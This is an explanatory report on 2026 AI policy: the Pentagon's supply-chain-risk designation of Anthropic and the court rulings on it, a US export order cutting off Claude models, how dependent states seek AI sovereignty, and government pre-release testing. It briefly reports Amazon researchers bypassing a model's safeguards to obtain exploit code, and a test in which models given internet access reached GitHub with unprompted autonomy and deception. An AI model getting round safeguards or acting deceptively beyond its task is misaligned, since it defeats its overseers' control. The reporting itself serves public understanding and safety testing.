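In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic were discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for unclassified work. The Pentagon said Anthropic must first remove every usage limit in their contract and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Judge Rita Lin, who heard the company's lawsuit in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, found that Anthropic agreed to drop most of its limits. The company kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, said autonomous warfare could mean that Claude would identify a military target, decide that it met the criteria for attack, and launch the weapon.

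On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy. In a memorandum section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he told officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Under such a clause, the law is the only limit on a model's use, even if the supplier's own policy is stricter. The department's lawyers would usually be the first to decide what the law allows, and their decision on a classified use might be final because nobody outside the department would know enough to object.

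Amodei explained the two limits in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI had changed what was possible in surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

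Anthropic's reliability argument is about engineering, and better models could make it obsolete. Its argument that the law is outdated is harder to make to a customer, who can reply that updating the law is a job for Congress, not for a contractor writing contract terms. Amodei told Michael that both limits came from knowing how the models behave, not from second-guessing the military. But Anthropic also said that giving up the limits would "contradict our deeply held values", so its objection was partly moral. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if the two sides could not agree.

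### The ultimatum

The emails stayed polite while the disagreement spread to the press. In January Amodei called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies in a long published essay, and in February he discussed the subject with the New York Times. News reports quoted Hegseth as saying his department would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars".

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. The government did not dispute the account of the meeting that Anthropic's head of policy later gave the court. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over his department. He did not suggest that the model was insecure. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk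 and stop it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency. Or the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits.

The Pentagon never carried out the second threat, so no court has decided whether the act can force a developer to drop its terms of use or retrain a model. Using the act would have changed little for the copies of Claude already on classified networks, where only the contract restricted the military's use. It would have mattered more for later versions, but a government that forces an unwilling company to train a model still has to trust that company to do it properly.

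Anthropic refused on February 26. Amodei wrote in a public statement that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree to the demand. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

### The orders of February 27

President Trump responded on social media at 3:47 the next afternoon. He ordered every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out, and threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company did not help. About an hour later, Hegseth announced he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the US military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have stopped Amazon, a Pentagon supplier, from renting computers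 to Anthropic. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed such an order.

Civilian agencies began to comply that day. The General Services Administration suspended Claude on a platform it runs for other agencies, and the Treasury and the State Department soon stopped using Claude. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which had helped Anthropic build its nuclear classifier, sent the company stop-work orders and paused projects that used its models.

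OpenAI announced its agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. It accepted the principle of lawful use but says it kept safeguards and some limits of its own, including one on domestic surveillance. Amodei called these safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that leaked a few days later.

The surveillance terms drew criticism, and in early March OpenAI and the Pentagon revised them. Under the new wording, the Pentagon may not intentionally use the models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sources. US agencies can often buy such data legally, so the Pentagon appears to have accepted a limit on something lawful a few days after punishing Anthropic for insisting on one. OpenAI's limit may be easier for the Pentagon to accept because it covers only intentional surveillance. Even so, the revision suggests that the Pentagon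 could accept some restrictions from a supplier that endorsed its general principle.

The paperwork for Anthropic's designation followed Hegseth's announcement. Michael wrote a four-page risk memo dated Monday, March 2, one business day after the announcement. Hegseth signed the formal determinations on March 3, and Anthropic received notice on March 4. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." The two sides did not reach a deal, and Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9.

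### The case for the Pentagon

The Pentagon's argument does not depend on Anthropic having bad intentions. A military has to plan on its tools working, and elected officials answer for how it uses them. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, put the principle well in a statement. He said a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but it cannot expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

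Vague limits make this worse because somebody has to decide when surveillance becomes "mass" surveillance, or how much human involvement keeps a weapon from being autonomous, and they may have to decide in the middle of an operation. The D.C. Circuit thought the dispute over Claude's use in an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would perform as needed.

The developer's influence over each new version adds to the uncertainty, because testers can miss changes they do not think to look for. The court noted that restrictions in Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. When a supplier calls certain military uses wrong, the buyer has reason to wonder how the next version will handle similar tasks.

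All this is a good reason to buy from someone else, which Anthropic accepted the Pentagon could do, but a weaker reason to declare the company a security risk. Notice & Comment, a law blog, pointed out that the department could have ended the relationship gradually through ordinary procurement. The Pentagon's lawyers replied that this would not deal with Anthropic as a subcontractor, since other companies build Claude into what they sell to the military. Judge Lin answered that Michael's memo had not mentioned this problem and that ordinary rules already restrict subcontracts with excluded companies. But one rule she cited exempts off-the-shelf commercial products, so the ordinary rules may have left a real gap.

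### Two laws, two courts

Hegseth excluded Anthropic under two statutes, which define a supply chain risk differently and send challenges to different courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A Pentagon power that Congress created after concerns in 2010 about attacks through global suppliers | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, for federal agencies generally |
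| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Advance notice to the supplier | The statute does not require it | Required, unless national security makes the matter urgent |
| Where a supplier can sue | Federal district court | The D.C. Circuit only |
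| Result for Anthropic | Judge Lin set the designation aside on August 27, 2026 | The court upheld the exclusion by 2–1 on September 25, 2026 |

Both laws also require the official to find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Croxton (2026) noted in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the label usually goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments.

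### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin had provisionally blocked the measures on March 26, and in August she found that they violated both the law and the Constitution. She reasoned that Section 3252 concerns covert acts by an adversary, and that arguing openly about a contract is not such an act. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, but Lin thought that if distrust were enough, the statute would place no real limit on the secretary.

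The Pentagon had also skipped steps meant to catch mistakes. Its regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. Hegseth's letters to Congress were supposed to discuss the milder measures he had considered, but they mentioned none. Anthropic had no chance to respond beforehand, when it could have corrected the memo's main technical error, which was about the company's access to deployed models.

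Lin's most serious finding was that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. To prove this, a company must show that its speech was a substantial motive for the government's action, though the government can still win by proving that it would have done the same anyway. Lin based her finding about motive on the officials' own words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "a master class in arrogance", and Michael had written in a memo that the risk had grown as the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press.

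The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin did not believe this. The limits had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave the company a top secret facility clearance. The record did not mention a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. The government had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said, which implied that accepting the clause would not have removed the danger.

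Anthropic lost parts of the case. Lin rejected its separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and ruled for several agencies that had taken no final action against the company.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

A month later, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reached the opposite result under § 4713, a 2018 law. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of § 3252 but found § 4713 broader, because it covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product to deny some of its functions. The majority held that Anthropic does this when it trains Claude not to perform certain tasks. It assumed that the company had "noble intentions" but considered them irrelevant, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

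The majority also accepted that Hegseth had no suitable milder option. It held that he could make a clean break without first examining every use of Claude by every major contractor, and that even if he was wrong to skip advance notice, the error did no harm. Anthropic received the supporting documents on March 19 and responded, and on June 3 Hegseth refused to change his mind. An earlier reply would probably have failed too, but this also raises doubts about whether anyone at the Pentagon was open to persuasion.

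On free speech, the two courts disagreed about why the same officials had acted. The D.C. Circuit concluded that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

The timing gives the appeals court some support. Hegseth made his threat on February 24, two days before Amodei's public refusal, and he was demanding that Anthropic accept a contract term. But the press had been covering the dispute for weeks by then, and the contract term cannot explain the wider ban. Anthropic had not refused any request from the Treasury or from the contractors whose unrelated business Hegseth tried to forbid. For those measures, Lin's explanation that the government wanted to make an example of the company is more convincing. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the narrower exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, so both courts could be right about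 the measures before them. That is harder to argue for the two designations, because Hegseth made them at the same time and based them largely on the same memo.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought the majority had misread "manipulate". The word comes at the end of a statutory list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so she concluded that it covers only subversive and deceptive acts. On her reading, the law would not cover an open refusal to allow certain uses. She warned that any replacement for Anthropic would face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat."

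The statute's wording partly supports each side. Congress attached "maliciously" to one item in the list but not to "manipulate", which suggests that it did not mean to require a bad motive for manipulation. It also chose "any person" where the older law has "an adversary". But the majority's reading is broad. Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so on this reading OpenAI manipulates its product too. Because OpenAI runs its own safeguards, it arguably has more power to interrupt the Pentagon's use than Anthropic ever had.

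The ruling also does not fit the facts of the dispute well. Most of the restrictions that the majority called manipulation were trained into the model. The dispute was over two contractual limits, and the Pentagon had not given the trained restrictions as the reason for its ultimatum.

The requirement that no milder measure be available might limit how the law is used, but only if courts closely examine the government's claim that none is, and this court accepted that a clean break was necessary. CCIA, a technology industry association that had supported Anthropic in court, objects in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision leaves contractors unsure what counts as a risk. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had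 in mind.

### What the government may still do

Neither ruling requires the Pentagon to use Claude. Under Lin's decision, the Pentagon may choose another supplier and end its contracts by lawful means. The agencies that acted on the president's order cannot enforce it, and contractors may do non-military business with Anthropic.

The D.C. Circuit's decision lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and out of work that contractors perform for it. A defence contractor could still use Claude for an airline customer, for example, but many contractors may decide that keeping the two kinds of work apart is not worth the trouble. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers from Blank Rome suggest that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. The narrower exclusion could lead contractors to adopt voluntarily some of the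 wider boycott that Lin struck down.

Both results may change. The government appealed Lin's provisional March order to the federal appeals court for the western states, and the two sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. On October 13 Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's objection that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Anthropic also argued that it had received less procedural protection than alleged foreign terrorist organisations, which normally get notice before the government designates them. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted on November 20, before the court had decided on the request, that it would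 probably grant it. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings favourable to the executive.

### Essential and a threat

Within four days in February, Hegseth threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security and then declared it a danger. Judge Lin took this as evidence that the fear of sabotage was not genuine.

The two positions are less contradictory than they sound. A supplier is most dangerous when the customer cannot do without it. A government that depended on a hostile country for fuel, for example, could sensibly call that supply both vital and a threat. The six months of continued use are also defensible. If the Pentagon feared only what Anthropic might put into a future version, it could safely keep using the versions it had already tested, even in a war.

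The government's behaviour over new models is much harder to explain. In April Anthropic briefed senior officials on Claude Mythos Preview and later gave government partners access. On April 17 Amodei and White House officials discussed working together on it. News reports cited in Lin's ruling indicated that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy the model at about that time. The D.C. Circuit had just refused to suspend the exclusion under § 4713.

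The Pentagon had said that Anthropic might tamper with new models, and Mythos was one of its new models. Tampering might have been less dangerous there than in a targeting system, because a model that searches for software flaws could miss some without endangering troops in battle. But a dishonest supplier could still do serious damage by hiding a flaw that it wanted a foreign government to exploit. Lin noted that the government had offered no evidence to explain why it would collaborate on such work with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

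The more plausible explanation is that officials wanted Anthropic's technology and objected to its conditions. Michael's March 4 email supports this explanation, as does Hegseth's praise for Claude in the meeting where he threatened the company. The Pentagon had a legitimate interest in removing the conditions, but it pursued that interest with a law written to keep saboteurs out of military computers.

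It is unclear whether the punishment has made other suppliers more obedient. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment, and eight companies accepted lawful-use terms in May, though some may have been willing to do so anyway. Anthropic's recovery, including its record share offering in November, does not show that the measures were harmless, because Lin's order had suspended the broadest of them within a month.

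## What can states do that have no leading AI company?

The Pentagon could pressure Anthropic because the company is American and has to obey American law. Most governments whose citizens and agencies use Claude have no such power over it. They depend on a foreign company and on its home government, which can order the company to stop serving them. The US Commerce Department gave such an order in June 2026, and within hours customers around the world lost access to Anthropic's two newest models.

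### Where the computing power and the models are

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) says that the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI, and that all fifty of the top-ranked models come from those two countries. Both figures come from an index of national AI projects by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS's August 2026 update, *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, says "virtually all" instead of "all fifty". The update cites LMArena, a leaderboard where people vote for the answer they prefer, so the ranking is only a rough guide to which models are best at tasks such as finding software flaws.

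The 90 percent figure is based on an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that, in May 2025, about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance was in the United States and 15 percent was in China. GPUs are the chips that train and run most AI models. The estimate was more than a year old when Woodward and Rogoyski used it, and it covers where the machines are, not who controls them.

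The American position looks even stronger when measured by ownership. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. A data centre that one of them runs in Ireland counts as Irish by location, but Washington can still give its owner orders. Publicly owned machines are an alternative, but the public sector's share of AI computing power had fallen below 20 percent by 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

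### The order of June 12

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing. Three days later, the company received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick.

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The department imposed this requirement through an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that a particular export now requires a licence. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that the department had previously sent such letters to the chipmaker Nvidia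 about sales to China.

Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply with the US government's directive, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was disabling both models for all customers, including Americans, because it could not otherwise be sure of complying. It had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Businesses that used the models through a cloud company also lost access. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

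Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The order followed a report from Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

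Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the department's export control bureau, later told Congress that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). That is a lighter procedure than the government's process for software flaws, which includes the State Department.

It is also unclear whether the Commerce Department had the power to issue the order. Someone abroad who sends Claude a question gets an answer, not the model's weights or source code. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had treated remote use of cloud software as not being an export, and a bill before Congress would give it authority over remote access. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the possible defence that a rival can ask a model enough questions to train a copy on the answers. The essay finds this weak because the export rules do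 not treat the mere possibility of reverse engineering as a release of technology. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, judged the legal authority "plausible" and the facts murky. A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, but the government withdrew the order a week later, so the courts may never settle the question.

### How it ended

On June 26 Lutnick allowed a list of "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. They were American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, so defenders in allied countries still had to wait. He lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, counted 18 days offline.

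In return, according to DW's account of Lutnick's letter, Anthropic promised to look for security risks and fix them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity to the US government. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but flags more harmless programming requests. Foreign governments had no known part in setting these terms, though their citizens now use the model and Anthropic reports its misuse to Washington.

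An earlier plan had given allies a clearer status. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a rule that put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control and sorted countries into three tiers, with 18 close allies at the top. Countries in the middle tier objected, and the Trump administration rescinded the rule that May, before its main obligations took effect. The June 2026 order had no tiers and at first made no exceptions for allies. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might become unavailable overnight.

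The episode might not be repeated. American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, which gives them a reason to resist further cutoffs. But on June 26 another developer also limited a new model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and gave the government their names. Woodward and Rogoyski expect governments to use a power again once they have shown that it works.

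### Why a cutoff can hurt defenders more than attackers

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that a dependent state can lose the best models for defence while attackers keep models that are nearly as good. A ban on foreign users immediately cuts off a hospital or power company in an allied country, because its supplier obeys the law. A criminal can still download an open-weight model and train away its safeguards, or get into a commercial one with a false account or a stolen key.

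The June 2026 cutoff was a mild test of this. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that losing Mythos had stunted allies' cyber capabilities, and CEPA, a think tank, also concluded that the cutoff hurt defenders. But it lasted less than three weeks, and defenders could fall back on Anthropic's previous models or its competitors' models. A longer ban covering several developers would be much worse.

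The argument also depends on who the attacker is. A state that has lost access to closed models can download the same open models that a criminal uses, so the two may have similar capabilities. The state would be at a disadvantage against an attacker with a stolen account for a better model, or a hostile government with its own leading developer. In July, British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, a new Chinese open-weight model, completed a simulated break-in in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded in six or seven. That gap is large enough to matter to a defender, although the testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability.

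### Four ways to depend less

States have tried to protect themselves by bargaining for access, backing a national company, building data centres and running open-weight models. The cost figures below measure different things and are accurate only to an order of magnitude.

| Response | Indicative cost | Dependence it reduces | Dependence it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining for access | Political concessions, often alongside large investments | Uncertainty about the supply of chips and models | The supplier's government and its laws |
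| Backing a national company | A projected $1–3 billion to train one leading model in late 2027 | The foreign developer | Foreign chips, and sometimes foreign capital |
| Building data centres | $3–5 billion for a centre with 100,000 AI processors | Foreign cloud companies | Imported chips, and a model to run on them |
| Running open-weight models | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | The developer's continuing permission | Chips, and somebody else's decision to release the next model |

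### Bargaining for access

The United Arab Emirates has negotiated a framework with the United States for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 is to build the campus and operate it with several American companies. In exchange, the Emirates accepted US export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. The country has also reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI at home and abroad since early 2024.

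The campus will bring a huge amount of computing power to the Emirates, but the chips and much of the expertise will still be American, and the campus will still be exposed to American law. The country has arguably made itself more dependent on Washington. Its protection is that a cutoff would also damage American companies' business on the site.

Britain has dealt with the developers directly. It signed voluntary memorandums of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, and its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models, helped probe Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. British users still lost access to the model on June 12, along with everyone else. No agreement with Anthropic could have prevented this, because the company was following an order from the US government. A state can get promises of good service and early information from a developer, but it would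 need Washington's assurance that neither will be interrupted.

Woodward and Rogoyski want dependent states to seek that promise, with published criteria for any restriction, consultation before it is imposed, exceptions for allies and remedies if something goes wrong. A later administration could still break it. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the problem to satellite navigation. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis, and Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States.

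A few states have something to bargain with. The Dutch company ASML leads the world in making the machines that print advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC is the dominant manufacturer of those chips. Most states have nothing comparable, so Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that they negotiate in groups.

### Backing a national company

France has Mistral, one of the few developers outside the United States and China whose models other countries build on. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) found that Mistral's models tie with Google's Gemma as the second most common starting point for national AI models, after Meta's Llama. An American order to stop serving foreigners would not apply to Mistral as it did to Anthropic.

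The US government could still affect Mistral through its hardware. Epoch AI's list of planned computing clusters includes a one-gigawatt campus in France that Mistral would use. The campus would hold about 500,000 chips, probably Nvidia's, and France and the Emirates have announced billions in investment for it. Mistral would then probably be training its models on American chips bought partly with Emirati money.

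A government that backs a national company also has to keep paying, or find investors who will. The cost of the final training run for a leading model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. The company may then come under foreign ownership. DeepMind began in London, but Alphabet now owns it, and its most capable models are American products. Britain therefore has some of the world's best AI researchers but no leading developer of its own.

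### Building data centres

In mid-2026, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, the European Union was planning four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI processors each, or 400,000 to 500,000 in all. Colossus 2, a single site belonging to SpaceX's AI business, already has about 550,000. European industry also pays roughly twice as much for electricity as American industry, which adds to the cost of every training run.

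A state that builds its own data centres will still import the processors. Nvidia supplies 45 percent of the infrastructure projects in the CNAS index. More than three-fifths of the national infrastructure and model projects have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. CNAS concludes that a country that builds data centres to avoid relying on American cloud companies will just rely on a different layer of American technology.

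Relying on imported chips is also a form of dependence, but it is easier to live with than relying on a foreign company's model. Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 the same day, whereas chips a country has already installed should keep working after an export ban. The ban would hurt later, when the owner wanted to expand or replace ageing hardware, and until then the country could negotiate or look for other suppliers.

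This advantage shrinks if a foreign company operates the data centre. Abu Dhabi's $3.5 billion "sovereign AI cloud", for example, runs on a service from Oracle, which is subject to American orders just as Anthropic was. A state that wants protection from a sudden cutoff should therefore care at least as much about who operates its data centres as about where they are, and it also needs AI models to run in them.

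### Running open-weight models

Running an open-weight model domestically is the cheapest protection against a sudden cutoff, since nobody can recall a copy that a government has stored. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that machines for sensitive government work and critical infrastructure would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting a model to a national language costs a few million more. The weights are useless without suitable hardware, and the developer of Kimi K3 recommends at least 64 AI processors to run it.

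A state that builds on open-weight models still depends on somebody to release the next one. Of the 25 national projects that disclose their base model, 14 use Llama. Chinese models, largely absent before 2025, are now used in six countries, but China could stop its companies from publishing their best models. In July 2026, the United States was reported to be considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. A group including Microsoft, Nvidia and Mistral responded with a public statement that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. If the United States did restrict Chinese models and its allies followed, a dependent state's main supplier and its fallback could both be subject to American decisions.

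Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store model weights themselves, own enough machines to run the models, and regularly practise switching over. They also recommend at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producer countries. In practice that means one American and one Chinese supplier, which is awkward for a state like the Emirates that has accepted limits on working with China. Two American suppliers would protect it against a dispute with one company but not against a US government order covering both.

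### The case against full self-sufficiency

A fully self-sufficient country would need its own chips, data centres, power, models and researchers. No country has all of these. Even the United States relies on Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines to make its chips. A small state could not afford self-sufficiency, since a single one-gigawatt data centre costs nearly $40 billion.

The EU, by contrast, could afford to train a leading model. Even the projected cost of $3 billion in late 2027 is a small fraction of the €200 billion that its InvestAI programme aims to mobilise. But the EU lacks things that are harder to buy quickly, including experienced research teams and enough cheap power, and it would have to repeat the effort with every generation of models.

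Most states don't need the best model for most of their work. The computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, so matching a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 could cost less than ten million in 2026. Switzerland trained a model, Apertus, from scratch. It is well behind the leaders, but the canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents, and it does this better than one of Meta's Llama models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that for countries behind the frontier, adopting AI quickly can matter more than owning it.

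A model that trails the leaders can also do much of the work of cyber defence, such as sorting through security logs, reviewing code and deciding which patches are most urgent. Most successful break-ins still exploit basic failings such as unpatched systems and default passwords, so Woodward and Rogoyski think a poorer state would almost certainly get more protection from fixing those than from training a model.

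The argument is weaker for finding new software flaws, because defenders are competing with attackers. A better American model does not make Ticino's translations worse, but it may weaken a power company's defences if attackers can use it to find flaws that the company's own model missed. A state with a good fallback at home therefore still has reason to bargain for the best models, and to try to get Washington's promise before the next letter.

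## How do governments learn what a new model can do?

A new model runs on its developer's computers for weeks or months before any customer can use it. During that time, nobody outside the company knows what the model can do unless the company tells them. A government that trained such models itself would hear from its own engineers, but none is known to do so. Once the model goes on sale, officials and attackers alike can test it.

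Officials learned of the December cryptography findings early because Anthropic and OpenAI chose to tell them. Britain and the United States also have institutes that ask developers for access to new models before release, so their governments do not have to wait for a company to volunteer bad news.

### The British and American testers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It is not a regulator, and developers give it unreleased models voluntarily. In its cyber tests, AISI normally has the developer's classifiers switched off, because it wants to know the most that a model can do and leaving them on would partly test the classifiers instead.

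Testing this way is itself risky. In one evaluation, AISI gave the models internet access so they could find their own tools as a real attacker would, OpenAI explained. The models' activity reached GitHub, a site where programmers share code. AISI had never seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. It warned GitHub and then published an account of the incident.

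The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. Both agreements remain in effect under updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In May 2026 CAISI also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing on classified systems.

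The two institutes differ most in what they make public. AISI publishes technical reports under its own name. The earlier American agreements did not provide for public transparency, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out. CAISI did publish some results but then stopped, and in August Congress began asking why.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the centre has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the centre has had no permanent leader since. It also has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report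 informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that officials there could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money.

### The Zero Energy test

AISI's best-documented result so far comes from a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC, Britain's cybersecurity agency, helped review the design. The fictional company does sensitive commercial research and follows many good security practices. Earlier AISI networks contained a weakness planted for the models to find, but AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) stresses that this one had no intentional way in.

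Each model had to gain administrative control of the company's research systems, with no guidance beyond that goal. AISI tested three OpenAI models, all with their cyber safeguards disabled.

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (older) | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved all 11 runs that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

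The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The gap between the old model and the new ones is far too wide to be luck, but twelve successes in a row do not prove that the model always succeeds. A model with a true success rate of 80 percent would succeed in all twelve runs about 7 percent of the time.

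AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two models could break into a well-defended network. It contrasts this with a result from eight months earlier, in April, when Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. The two newer models also did original security research during the attack, which AISI had not seen in its earlier networks.

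Zorz (2026) lists AISI's many caveats in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. Automated protection ran on the machines, but no human or AI security team was watching or responding. AISI had turned off one of Windows' built-in defences because it worked badly in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest patches. The network was small, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the old equipment found in most companies. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, which let them skip an early stage of the break-in.

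The lack of defenders is the most important caveat. An alert security team would have a good chance of noticing a 15-hour attack, so the result doesn't imply a 100 percent success rate against real companies. The configuration error matters less for the comparison between models, provided GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantage and still failed. The test may also understate the risk in some ways. AISI thinks that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a skilled human guiding the model could all improve the results, and old equipment often makes real networks easier to attack.

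OpenAI already suspected much of this. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, it had said that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber capability, the top level in its own safety framework. A model can reach that level by devising and carrying out new attacks on hardened targets when given only a broad goal, which is close to what Zero Energy tests. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra the rating at launch, about two weeks before AISI published, so the public heard first from the company. AISI checked the claim, which is useful because a developer can gain customers by making its product sound dangerously powerful.

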